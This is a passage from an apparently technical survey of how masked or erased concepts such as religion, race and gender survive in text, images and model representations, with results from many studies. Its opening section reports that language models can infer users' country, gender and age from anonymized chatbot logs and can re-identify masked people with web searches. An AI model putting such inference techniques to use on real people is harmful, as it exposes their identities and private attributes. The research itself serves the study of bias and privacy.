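Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, give clearer baselines. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which users described themselves, and asked Llama 3.3 to infer three attributes from the rest. Their measure, weighted F1, combines how many members of each group the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. The baseline always chooses the largest group:

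| Attribute | Llama 3.3 | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The result for country reflects more than style. Portuguese is a strong clue that someone lives in Brazil, and the filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so a question about prices in a local currency could pass through it. The model also made systematic errors. It misclassified half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and didn't correctly identify anyone over 45. Relying on stereotypes can therefore produce good average scores while failing for people who don't fit them.

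Newer models can add web searches to these inferences. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested several models on interview transcripts generated from public information about real people. They selected transcripts whose subjects the models could identify, then masked the names of people, organisations and places. At least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of cases, although any single model would succeed less often. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, but several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

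### Is a proxy part of the concept?

Whether a remaining clue counts as a failure of masking depends on how the researcher defines the concept. If the concept is "contains a word for a racial group", masking "Black" removes it completely, and the dialect in "we been knowing that" is only a correlated feature. If the concept is "expresses a Black identity", the dialect is arguably part of it, so the masking is incomplete.

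De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar distinction. They swapped the gendered words in each biography, and their simplest classifier changed its predicted occupation in 5.5% of cases. This shows how the classifier responds to different pronouns in the same biography, but not how it would respond if the person had a different gender, because that person might also have attended a different college or chosen a different specialism.

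Researchers can apply a narrow definition consistently, and they know what to change and what to hold fixed. But a narrow definition can make an unfair classifier look fair. If a moderation system ignores the word "Black" but penalises African American English, an experiment that changes only that word will show no effect.

A broad definition makes it hard to decide how much to remove. Asthma is a proxy for race in the nursing notes, but it is also a medical fact that a clinical model may need. Staab and colleagues describe a text about shades of lipstick from which anonymisation had removed every explicit sign that the writer was a woman. GPT-4 still guessed her gender from the topic, and the researchers were unsure whether to call this a leak. Alexander and colleagues object more generally to treating gender as something one can switch off, because removing every trace of it from a letter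 would also remove some of the applicant's experiences and strengths.

The definition of the concept should depend on the purpose. A researcher can leave the mention of sunset in place when studying how a classifier responds to the word "Muslims", but has to change it too when studying whether the classifier treats jokes about Muslim life differently. The researcher should settle the definition before testing the masked text, because otherwise it would be easy to dismiss any clue that a probe finds as outside the concept.

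## How a masked concept survives in images

Researchers usually mask a concept in a photograph by painting over the region that shows it. Painting over the mosque in the Ramadan meme leaves the man, the watch and the evening sky visible. The painted area may still have the outline of a dome and a minaret, and the mosque's shadow may still lie across the street. The paint can also change the classifier's score for reasons unrelated to mosques.

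### The background and other objects

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested how well a model could tell photographs of men from photographs of women with parts of each picture hidden. They used COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and derived the gender labels from its captions. For each kind of masking, they trained a new classifier on masked photographs and tested it on others masked in the same way.

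| What the classifier could see | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.93 |
| Everything outside the person's silhouette | 0.80 |
| Everything outside a rectangle around the person | 0.71 |
| Only a white silhouette on black | 0.75 |
| Only a white rectangle on black | 0.58 |

A rectangle over the person hides the face, body, clothes and most held objects, but a classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.71 on COCO photographs using only the surroundings. On a second dataset, OpenImages, the AUROC was 0.63. A classifier trained on the masked COCO photographs reached 0.61 on OpenImages, so the two datasets share some of the clues.

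Some of these clues are objects. The researchers trained a simple model using only a list of which of COCO's 80 kinds of object appeared in each photograph, and it reached 0.75. Skateboards and ties suggested men, while handbags and hair driers suggested women. A mask over the person would often hide a tie, so this figure doesn't measure the background alone. But the information was spread across many weak clues that add up, as with the words in a caption. A list of only 30 kinds of object, chosen at random, still gave 0.67.

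*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested how much gender information reached the outputs of classifiers trained to name objects. An attacker was given only the object scores and guessed whether the photograph showed a man or a woman. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column gives the classifier's F1 score for naming objects, out of 100.

| Masking | Attacker's accuracy | Object F1 |
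|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 53.8 |
| Face blacked out | 69.5% | 51.8 |
| Person blurred | 68.2% | 50.3 |
| Silhouette blacked out | 65.7% | 48.7 |
| Rectangle blacked out | 64.0% | 41.8 |

Even the rectangle removed only about a third of the attacker's advantage over guessing, and it lowered the classifier's F1 by 12 points. An attacker that saw the correct object labels instead of a classifier's scores identified gender correctly 67.7% of the time. A classifier that named every object perfectly would therefore reveal more about gender than the one that received blacked-out silhouettes. Some of the gender information is in the correct labels themselves, so a classifier can remove it only by getting objects wrong.

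Another approach is to let a network choose which pixels to hide. Meister and colleagues examined a method from Wang's team that hides whatever reveals gender while trying to keep the objects recognisable. About 77% of the hidden pixels were in the background, which is not very surprising because people filled less than a fifth of the average photograph. Still, the method hid about 20% of all background pixels, some of which the classifier may need.

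### The outline of the mask

The white silhouettes in the first table contain no faces, colours or surroundings, but the AUROC on them was still 0.75. Hair, clothing and posture affect a person's outline. A rectangle removes the outline but keeps the person's position and size. In the COCO photographs, women took up 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for men.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this kind of leakage on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They used attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision, to choose which pixels to remove. They then trained a new classifier on the masks alone, which were black-and-white maps of the missing pixels. With the most informative masks, the new classifier was right almost 80%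 of the time, compared with 85% for one trained on the full pictures and 10% for guessing.

Attribution methods generate masks to explain a particular prediction, so these masks probably contain more information about the class than hand-drawn outlines would. The experiment shows how much class information a mask can leak, but a mask over a mosque may leak much less.

Rong and colleagues also derived an equation that separates the outline from the visible pixels. They wrote it for the task label, but it holds for a concept C too. If M is the mask and X′ is the masked image,

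I(X′;C) = I(X′;C | M) + I(M;C) − I(M;C | X′)

The first term on the right is the information the masked image adds once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask itself, and the third is the part of the mask's information that the masked image alone does not provide.

Suppose half the memes in a collection show a mosque, the other half show some other building, and a researcher paints over every building in flat grey. Suppose also that the outline always distinguishes a mosque from the other buildings and that the remaining pixels contain no clue. The first term is then 0 and the second is 1 bit. The third term is 0 because anyone can see where the grey is, so the masked image still contains the full 1 bit about the concept. If the researcher filled the gap so well that nobody could find it, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0.

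To get closer to this ideal, Rong and colleagues replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise. They then trained a small network to detect the filled pixels. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was a flat colour, but many more with the new method.

The new fill also made their evaluations of attribution methods more consistent. One evaluation removed the most important pixels first, and another removed the least important first. The rank correlation between their rankings of eight attribution methods was −0.01 with a flat fill and 0.61 with the new fill. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same technique to reduce leakage through the shape of the removed area.

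Averaging works best for scattered pixels and small gaps. A smooth patch the size of a mosque would still be easy to see. If a researcher masks only the religious pictures, any visible patch reveals the concept, whatever its shape, just as a placeholder does in a caption.

### Shadows, reflections and repainted objects

A mask that follows an object's edge leaves the object's effects on the rest of the scene visible. If the mask covers a minaret, its shadow may remain on the pavement or its reflection in a puddle. If the mask covers a kneeling man, the carpet may still be creased where he knelt. A larger mask would cover these marks, but it would also hide more of the scene that has nothing to do with the object.

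Generative fill, or inpainting, replaces the masked region with new content that fits the surroundings. Like a language model filling in a blank, it can restore the masked concept from context. If the mask misses the tip of the minaret, or if the street is full of people in prayer caps, the most plausible fill may be another mosque.

Software that fills in the masked area cannot add information about the original picture, but it can make the remaining clues easier to use. For example, a classifier might miss the tip of a minaret but recognise the mosque that the software paints beneath it. The new texture may also differ slightly from the rest of the photograph, which would let a network find the filled area and its outline.

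*OCCAM* uses generative fill to measure how much image classifiers depend on particular concepts. A multimodal language model lists concepts in the picture, a second model marks the region for each one, and an inpainting model called LaMa fills that region. In one experiment, the researchers picked the three most influential concepts for each of several classifiers that match images to text. They then removed these concepts cumulatively, starting with the least influential of the three:

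| Classifier | No concepts removed | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (largest version) | 77% | 27% | 13% | 8% |
| SigLIP | 78% | 29% | 17% | 14% |

The figures are the classifiers' accuracy. *OCCAM* suggests that SigLIP holds up better because it relies on evidence spread more widely across the picture. That is plausible, but SigLIP may also be better at using shadows, outlines or repainted objects. The large initial drops are hard to interpret because the fill may have damaged other information. Removing random regions of the same size would show how much of each drop was specific to the concept.

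The researchers used the Fréchet inception distance to check whether the fill made the pictures look unnatural. It compares the overall statistics of two image collections and is zero when the collections are identical. The distances between the original and edited pictures were 0.76 and 1.20 on two datasets, which the researchers considered negligible. But software that repainted every object exactly as it was would score zero. The distance measures how realistic the edited pictures look as a group, so it could be low even if a concept survived in all of them.

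### Signals without a location

A region mask also requires the concept to occupy a specific part of the image, and *OCCAM* discards any concept that its segmentation model cannot find. In the Ramadan meme, dusk is another clue to religion, but the evening light falls on the whole scene, so masking it would mean covering the entire photograph.

Meister and colleagues predicted gender from only the average red, green and blue values of each COCO photograph, with an AUROC of 0.58. They think this worked because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appeared in close-up. The signal is weak, but masking the person would not remove it.

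Race in medical images is a much stronger example. A mask could cover a chest tube on an X-ray, but radiologists know of no place where an X-ray shows a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the models identified Black patients with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The AUROC was still at least 0.95 when the researchers tested each model on the other two collections.

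To find where the information was, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine equal squares in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study. Whichever square they blacked out, a model trained on the rest distinguished white patients from others with an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91. When they trained models on one square at a time, the top middle square gave 0.88 and the bottom middle square gave 0.60, so the information was unevenly distributed but highly redundant. Even after they shrank the X-rays to 4 × 4 pixels, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.66.

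Gichoya and colleagues also separated each X-ray into fine detail and gradual changes in brightness, and trained models on one or the other. Both kinds of model predicted race well. The models trained on fine detail remained accurate even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray.

None of the possible explanations the team tested came close to matching the models' performance. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Capping the brightness of the brightest areas, to hide differences in bone density, left the models' AUROC at 0.96. But it fell to 0.75 when the team trained a model on data in which the groups had the same distribution of diseases. Balancing data usually means discarding some of it, which could explain part of the fall, but visible signs of disease may matter more than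 the diagnosis labels alone suggest.

Other kinds of scan may contain less of this information. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from ultrasound videos of the heart. The race predictions also worked poorly at other hospitals and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups, which researchers can at least try to measure and balance.

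The X-ray study also shows why the method of testing matters. When the researchers blurred only the test images, without retraining the model, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72. But models trained on images blurred by removing fine detail remained accurate until the blur was severe. The amount of blur may have differed between the two experiments, but part of the drop in the first probably came from showing the model a kind of image it had never seen.

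### When the mask itself changes the score

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and ran them through ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier. As they blacked out more squares, the classifier increasingly labelled the pictures "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. By the time they had covered a quarter of each picture, most of the labels had little to do with what was still visible.

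The classifier also changed its answers quickly when the researchers covered the least important squares first. Someone who covered one of those squares and saw the answer change could easily conclude that it contained something important.

The same bias affected LIME, a popular explanation method that hides regions of an image and estimates their importance from how the output changes. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME selected with different colours overlapped barely more than random selections would. Hiding the regions it rated as important changed the classifier's answer about as often as hiding random ones.

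A control patch can show how much of a drop in score comes from the masking itself. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives the Ramadan meme a hatefulness score of 0.70. A grey box over the mosque lowers the score to 0.45, while a box of the same size over the sky lowers it to 0.50. If the sky contributes nothing to the score and the box is equally disruptive in both places, only 0.05 of the 0.25 drop is due to the mosque.

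Another solution is to use a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares and turns each one into a vector. A researcher can then delete the vectors for the masked region instead of painting over it. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer usually kept its original answer even after they deleted much of the picture this way. When the answer changed, the new one was usually still related to the picture. However, each remaining vector includes its square's position, so the model could in principle infer the shape of the gap.

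Training on masked pictures also helps. Retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the squares removed at random made its predictions much more stable. But retraining can make leakage worse, because the classifier can learn to associate mask shapes with classes. Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right. If the mask always covers the object, a retrained classifier can use the mask's position to predict the answer.

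Random masks avoid this problem because their shape is unrelated to the concept. But the retrained classifier is a different model, and may not use the concept in the same way as the classifier the researcher wanted to explain.

Flat fills are still used with newer models. In *CIGMA*, Maliha and Hougen measure how much multimodal models such as LLaVA rely on the background of a picture. They search for the 35% of the picture that best preserves the model's prediction when the rest is replaced with its average colour, then compare the effects of painting over this foreground and painting over the background. The search favours foregrounds for which a flat background does little harm to the prediction, but it does not limit the harm from a flat foreground. The comparison may therefore understate the models' dependence on backgrounds.

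### Choosing what to put in the gap

The main ways to fill a masked region have different weaknesses:

| Method | How the concept can survive | How the picture can become unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or black box | The outline or size of the box is plainly visible | Large flat patches are rare in photographs |
| Blurring | Colour, posture and rough shape remain inside the region | One blurred object in a sharp picture looks odd |
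| Generative fill | The software may repaint the concept or leave a detectable outline | The result may contain strange textures or objects |
| Replacement with another object | The new object may have a similar size or shape | Lighting, scale or context may not match |

With all four methods, clues can also remain outside the masked region. When Wang and colleagues compared blurring with blacking out the same silhouettes, blurring left more information about gender but did less damage to object recognition. For generative fill, *OCCAM* tests only how natural the pictures look, not whether the more realistic picture also hides the concept better.

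If a researcher replaces the mosque with a town hall, the change in score reflects the difference between the two buildings. That comparison may be useful for studying a moderation system, but the town hall could also affect the score in other ways, perhaps by making the meme look political. Averaging the results over several replacement buildings would reduce this problem. Changing the shadows, crowd and light to match the new building would bring the picture closer to a true counterfactual input, but the researcher would then have to decide which of these changes belong to the concept.

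## How text and image restore each other's missing information

In the Ramadan meme, the word "Muslims" and the picture of the mosque both reveal the religion, so masking only one does little to hide it. A caption and a picture can also jointly reveal a concept that neither reveals alone. Someone who checks the masked caption and the masked picture separately will then find nothing, but a classifier that receives both can still infer the concept.

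### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a way to tell these cases apart in 2010, called partial information decomposition. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) is one of several recent papers that apply it to models combining images and text. These papers usually decompose information about the task label or the model's answer, but the method works equally well for a concept C. It splits what the text T and the image V together reveal about C into four parts:

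I(T,V;C) = R + U_T + U_V + S

R is redundant information, which either modality provides by itself. U_T is information found only in the text, and U_V is information found only in the image. S is synergistic information, which appears only when the two are combined. The table gives a pure case of each, for a yes-or-no concept that is present half the time. The last three columns show how many bits of information about C are available.

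| Kind | Text | Image | Text alone | Image alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | C | C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unique to text | C | Coin flip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to image | Coin flip | C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Synergistic | Coin flip | C XOR the text's coin flip | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The text alone provides R + U_T, and the image alone provides R + U_V. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) notes that the image adds U_V + S for someone who already has the text. By the same logic, deleting the whole text removes U_T + S and leaves R + U_V. The deletion therefore removes no information about the concept if all of it is redundant, but removes all of it if it is entirely synergistic, even though the text alone provides none.

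Real memes usually mix clues from text and image. Suppose masking leaves the caption "waiting for sunset like" above a photograph of an untouched plate of dates. Together they suggest a fast that is about to end, although the caption alone could be about photographers and the photograph alone could be an advertisement for fruit.

Splitting such a mixture requires a further definition, because there are four unknowns and researchers can measure only three quantities: the information in the text alone, in the image alone, and in both together. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition. It considers every hypothetical dataset that keeps the text's real relationship to the concept and the image's, but may pair texts and images differently. The information unique to the text is the least that the text adds to the image in any of these datasets.

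For example, suppose half of all captions mention fasting and half of all pictures show a sunset, independently of each other, and a meme is about Ramadan only if it has both. The caption and picture together provide 0.81 bits about the concept, and each provides 0.31 alone. In an imaginary dataset where fasting and sunsets always occur together, neither adds any information once the other is known. The definition therefore counts the 0.31 bits as redundant and the other 0.50 as synergistic. Choi and colleagues tested their neural estimator on this case and got 0.26 bits of redundancy and 0.47 of synergy, with the small remainder assigned to the unique parts. Because the two clues were independent, "redundant" information doesn't require the text and image to repeat each other.

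Engineers often want more redundancy between modalities. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* tries to exploit it to help models cope when one modality is ambiguous or corrupted. Antar, Ador and colleagues (2026), in *UniSafe*, built a detector of hateful content that works with any subset of its modalities. They attribute most of its robustness to modality dropout, which randomly hides a whole modality during training. Breiteneder, Belal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, pursue the same goal for memes whose text is missing. Such training probably makes it less effective to mask a concept in only one modality, since the model learns to reach the same decision without the missing part.

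### Words printed in the image

Most memes have a caption printed across the picture, so a multimodal classifier receives the caption twice, once as text and once as pixels. Deleting "Muslims" from the text input leaves the word in the picture, where an image encoder may be able to read it.

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) compared classifiers that used only the text side or only the image side of CLIP. The figures are AUROCs:

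| Dataset | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Harm-C (COVID-19) | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Harm-P (US politics) | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The paper suggests that the image-only classifier did better because the caption is in the picture and CLIP can implicitly read it. This explanation fits the change since 2020, when the better image-only model reached only 0.58 on Hateful Memes and the text-only model reached 0.69. It also fits the small benefit of adding the text separately. HateCLIPper, a classifier that combines CLIP's text and image vectors, reached 0.81 on Hateful Memes but did slightly worse than the image alone on Harm-C.

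But CLIP's text encoder may be poor at this task. Its score of 0.63 is lower than the text-only result from 2020, although the test memes were different. CLIP may also be better than older models at recognising people and symbols. A more direct test would be to paint over the printed words and retrain the image-only classifier. If its AUROC fell back towards 0.58, the higher score probably came from reading those words.

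Some models represent a printed word much like the thing it names. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) gave two models a photograph of each of 1,000 kinds of object and a picture of its written name. They then tried to match the photographs with the names using only the models' internal representations. In a late layer of Qwen3-VL, the closest match was correct 14.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This rose to 48.6% after the researchers re-expressed the representations in terms of local clusters. For LLaVA, an older model, the figure stayed below 5%. LLaVA doesn't represent the word and the object similarly enough to match them reliably this way, though it may still be able to read the word.

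A researcher who masks a word in a meme therefore has to mask it in the pixels too. Like other image masks, this one still reveals some information, since a grey bar over one word of a caption shows roughly how long the word was.

### Memes that need both halves

To build the Hateful Memes dataset, Kiela and colleagues placed captions from real memes on stock photographs, then added the harmless versions with a replaced picture or caption. Miyanishi and Nguyen (2023), in *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*, illustrate the design with three versions of the skunk meme:

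| Caption | Picture | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Love the way you smell today | Skunk | Hateful |
| Love the way you smell today | Rose | Harmless |
| Love the way skunks smell | Skunk | Harmless |

The original caption and the skunk picture each appear once in a hateful meme and once in a harmless one. If a dataset consisted entirely of such trios, the caption and the picture would each provide 0.25 bits of information about the label on their own, and 0.92 bits together. Under the definition above, 0.67 of those 0.92 bits would be synergistic.

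Full trios are rare in practice. Miyanishi and Nguyen found 162 hateful memes with a harmless partner in the part of the dataset they studied. They used a version with a different picture for 78 of these memes and a version with a different caption for the other 84. Most of the memes had only one kind of partner. Within a pair that differs only in its picture, the picture alone determines the label, so the real dataset may contain less synergy than we would expect from the trio.

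The dataset's design still matters for masking because it rewards classifiers for combining text and image. Checking the masked caption and the masked picture separately would miss the combined information that the dataset trains a classifier to use. This applies most clearly to concepts such as "insults a religious group", which, like hatefulness, can depend on the combination. It applies less to "mentions a religion", since one word is often enough to convey that concept.

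Choi and colleagues estimated the decomposition for the "hateful" label on 9,000 of these memes. Most of the information was unique to the text, with 0.05 bits of synergy and about 0.01 bits of redundancy. They then simulated a collection in which 70% of the memes had lost their text, with the chance of loss depending on the picture. When they used only the memes that were still complete, the information unique to the image rose from zero to 0.04 bits and the estimated synergy fell to zero, which would wrongly suggest that the combination of text and image didn't matter. Giving more weight to the kinds of meme that had often lost their text brought the estimates closer to the original values, with 0.03 bits of synergy and 0.01 bits unique to the image.

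These numbers are surprisingly low for a dataset designed around synergy, but they depend on the encoders. Choi and colleagues used ResNet-50 for the pictures and BERT for the text, and combining the two raised the AUROC only from 0.71 to 0.72. The image-only AUROC was 0.57, which suggests that the image encoder got little from the printed captions. The full system in *Unpacking Hateful Memes* reached 0.88 on the same dataset, so the memes contain information that the older encoders missed. A stronger image encoder that can read would probably also find much more redundancy.

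In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied the decomposition to the answers of 26 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions about images. Redundancy was again consistently small, as was information unique to the image. The models relied mostly on synergy for two of the question sets, and more on the text alone for the other two, one of which was medical. But a question about a picture rarely repeats what the picture shows, while a meme's picture usually contains the whole caption. Low redundancy in these tests is therefore weak evidence that a meme's text and image won't restore each other's masked information.

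### Why masking after the first mixing layer comes too late

Self-attention carries information between words and image regions. In a simplified layer, the vector h at position i becomes

h_i′ = h_i + Σ_j a_ij W h_j

where a_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W is a matrix of learned weights. Suppose the mosque's vector has the value 1 along a direction that indicates religion, and the vector for "sunset" has the value 0. If "sunset" gives the mosque 20% of its attention and W leaves this direction unchanged, its own value becomes 0.2. Deleting the mosque's vector after this layer leaves the 0.2 in place, and a later layer can multiply it by five. Deleting the vector before the layer leaves nothing for "sunset" to pick up.

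In VisualBERT, information can flow both ways between text and image from the first layer onwards, so a mask on one modality must be applied before that layer. In LLaVA and most other models that generate text, each position receives information only from earlier ones. The image usually comes first, so image information can reach the caption's positions, but caption information can't reach the image's. Erasing the vector for "Muslims" at a late layer still fails, because the words after it may already have absorbed its information.

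Xiu and colleagues avoided this problem by masking before the language model's first layer. To remove a modality, they replaced all of its vectors with random ones that had the same average and spread. An early mask can still leave image information behind if the image enters the model more than once. Kachko and colleagues explain that Qwen3-VL adds image features at several early layers, so a researcher would have to mask every entry point or change the picture itself.

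To see where the modalities mix, Kachko and colleagues divided the vectors at each layer they studied into 8,192 clusters. They called a cluster mixed if neither text nor image positions made up 80% of it.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 | 61 | 128 |

Masking at LLaVA's early layer may still leave information about the concept behind, even though the cluster count there is zero. That layer is the eighth, so attention could already have moved information from the image to the text. The vector for "sunset" can contain a trace of the mosque and still resemble other text vectors far more than image vectors. The cluster count measures whether text and image vectors are alike, which is a much stronger condition than leakage.

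### Changing one modality at a time

Kachko and colleagues also intervened on image positions, text positions or both. They moved the vectors at those positions towards the centre of a cluster, such as one for polar bears, and checked whether the model then wrote about that concept. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for relevance and for fluency, and they combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean. They used the best intervention strength for each concept.

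At LLaVA's eighth layer, moving image positions towards a cluster of mostly image vectors scored 1.31 for the median concept, and moving them towards a cluster of mostly text vectors scored 1.24. Moving text positions towards an image cluster scored 0.92. The model can therefore use a concept even when it comes from the other modality.

These interventions add concepts rather than erase them, and the scores are higher than a typical attempt would get because they use the best strength. Still, if either modality alone can bring a concept into the output, erasing it from only one is unlikely to keep it out.

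Another approach is to build a classifier with a separate branch for each modality. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Based on Causal Reasoning*, trained a model with one branch for text, one for images and one for the combination. To estimate the direct effect of the text, they kept the text branch's score and replaced the other two with learned constants. This blocks the image completely, because the text branch never receives it. Blocking the text of a meme would be less complete, because the image branch could still detect the caption printed on the image.

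Chen and colleagues wanted the final decision to depend less on either modality alone. They doubled the full score and subtracted the two single-modality scores. If z_t, z_i and z_k are the scores of the text, image and combined branches, and we simplify by adding them and setting the constants to zero, the result is

2(z_t + z_i + z_k) − z_t − z_i = z_t + z_i + 2z_k

The single-modality scores remain, with half the weight of the combined score. The actual method passes the sum through a nonlinear function, so this ratio varies, but the simple case shows that the subtraction does not necessarily remove a modality's direct effect.

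Miyanishi and Nguyen used the swapped memes to measure how much a classifier depends on the combination of text and image. They took its score for the hateful meme and subtracted its scores for the versions with a harmless picture and with a harmless caption. A classifier that gives these three memes 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.6, while one that uses only the caption might give them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and get −0.1. Replacing the whole picture or caption changes much more than one concept, so the measure shows whether the classifier combines text and image, but not which concept it infers from them.

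### Debiasing both sides of a CLIP-type model

CLIP-type models process images and text separately until the final comparison. One encoder turns the image into a vector v, and another turns the text into a vector t. The model then scales both vectors to length one and compares them with a dot product, v·t. This separation makes it possible to debias only the text side, which takes little computation because there are usually far fewer text prompts than images.

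One-sided debiasing can work if both encoders represent the concept along the same direction c. Removing c from the text vector gives t′ = t − (c·t)c, and then

v·t′ = v·t − (c·t)(c·v)

The image vector still contains the concept, but t′ has no component along c, so the image vector's component along c no longer affects the score.

However, the two encoders may use different directions for the same concept. Image and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions of the space, a pattern known as the modality gap. Suppose the text encoder represents religion in the first coordinate and the image encoder in the second. The prompt "a hateful post" has the vector (0.3, 0.4), and removing religion from the text side changes it to (0, 0.4). If adding a mosque to a picture raises the second coordinate of its vector by 0.5, the score rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 (ignoring the rescaling to length one).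 The image's religious content therefore still affects the score, because the removal only covered the coordinate that the text encoder uses for religion.

Joint debiasing looks for the concept's directions in both encoders and removes them. In this example, it would remove both coordinates, along with whatever else the text encoder stored in the second one. It can therefore damage more unrelated information than debiasing one encoder. Joint debiasing is necessary when a later classifier receives the image and text vectors themselves, because that classifier can use any concept information left in either.

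An image vector and a text vector can each show no trace of the concept when tested separately, yet reveal it once a model combines them. The system in *Unpacking Hateful Memes* multiplies transformed image and text vectors coordinate by coordinate. Suppose two matching coordinates are uninformative alone but have the same sign only in religious memes (a version of the XOR example). Their product is then positive only in those memes, so even a linear probe can detect the concept. An attacker testing a jointly debiased model should therefore also train on the combined representation that the classifier uses.

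## What removing a concept from internal representations leaves behind

Every clue to religion in the Ramadan meme passes through the representation H, so erasing religion there looks easier than searching for clues in the words and pixels. One way is to train the model to keep the concept out of H. Another is to edit H afterwards, either with a projection that stops linear probes from detecting the concept or with a more flexible method meant to stop nonlinear probes too. Most of the experiments use text alone, but the methods work on any list of numbers, including the H of a multimodal classifier.

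### Training an encoder to defeat an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to predict the concept from H while the model learns its task. Let a be the adversary's output and L a penalty for wrong predictions. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce L(a, C), and adjusts the rest of the model to reduce

L(f, Y) − λ L(a, C)

Because of the minus sign, training pushes the encoder, the part of the model that produces H, to increase the adversary's errors. The number λ sets how much this counts relative to the task.

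Gradient reversal, a technique from a 2015 paper by Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky, adjusts the encoder and the adversary in one pass. It places an extra layer between H and the adversary. The layer leaves H unchanged when the model makes predictions. When the training algorithm works backwards to find how each weight should change, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. If raising one coordinate of H would reduce the adversary's error, ordinary training would push the encoder to raise it, but the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to lower it. The adversary's own weights still change in the usual direction, so it keeps learning from any information about the concept that remains in H.

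A concept may remain in a representation even when the adversary trained to detect it does no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. They trained a small recurrent network, a type that Transformers have since replaced, to predict whether a tweet had originally contained happy or sad emojis. They also trained an adversary to predict the author's race from the network's internal representation. The race labels were dialect categories that other researchers had estimated from the tweet's words and the author's location. The classes were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

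After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same design on the same tweets, and it was right 56.0% of the time. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, the attacker reached 59.7%. The other tasks gave the same pattern, with the adversary near 50% and the attacker well above it:

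| Task | Concept | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing for race in the sentiment model, but only about a sixth for gender.

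The gap probably arises because the adversary trains against an encoder that changes at every step, while the attacker can train for as long as necessary on a fixed representation. A score of 49% shows that this adversary currently fails to recover race from the encoder's output. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the explanation that the encoder had learned to hide race only in its training tweets, because attackers trained on 90% of those tweets still reached 58% to 64% on the other 10%. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly also contained rarer words, which may have appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to disguise them.

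The researchers also tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the model couldn't learn the sentiment task at all. No setting worked best for every task, and none removed the concept completely.

Later work with stronger models supports this warning. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared earlier erasure methods on BERT, including an adversarial one that retrains BERT itself. Even the best of them left attackers 12 to 14 percentage points above chance when BERT had been fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above when BERT was unchanged. Researchers now routinely train a new attacker after removal.

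### Projecting out what a probe finds

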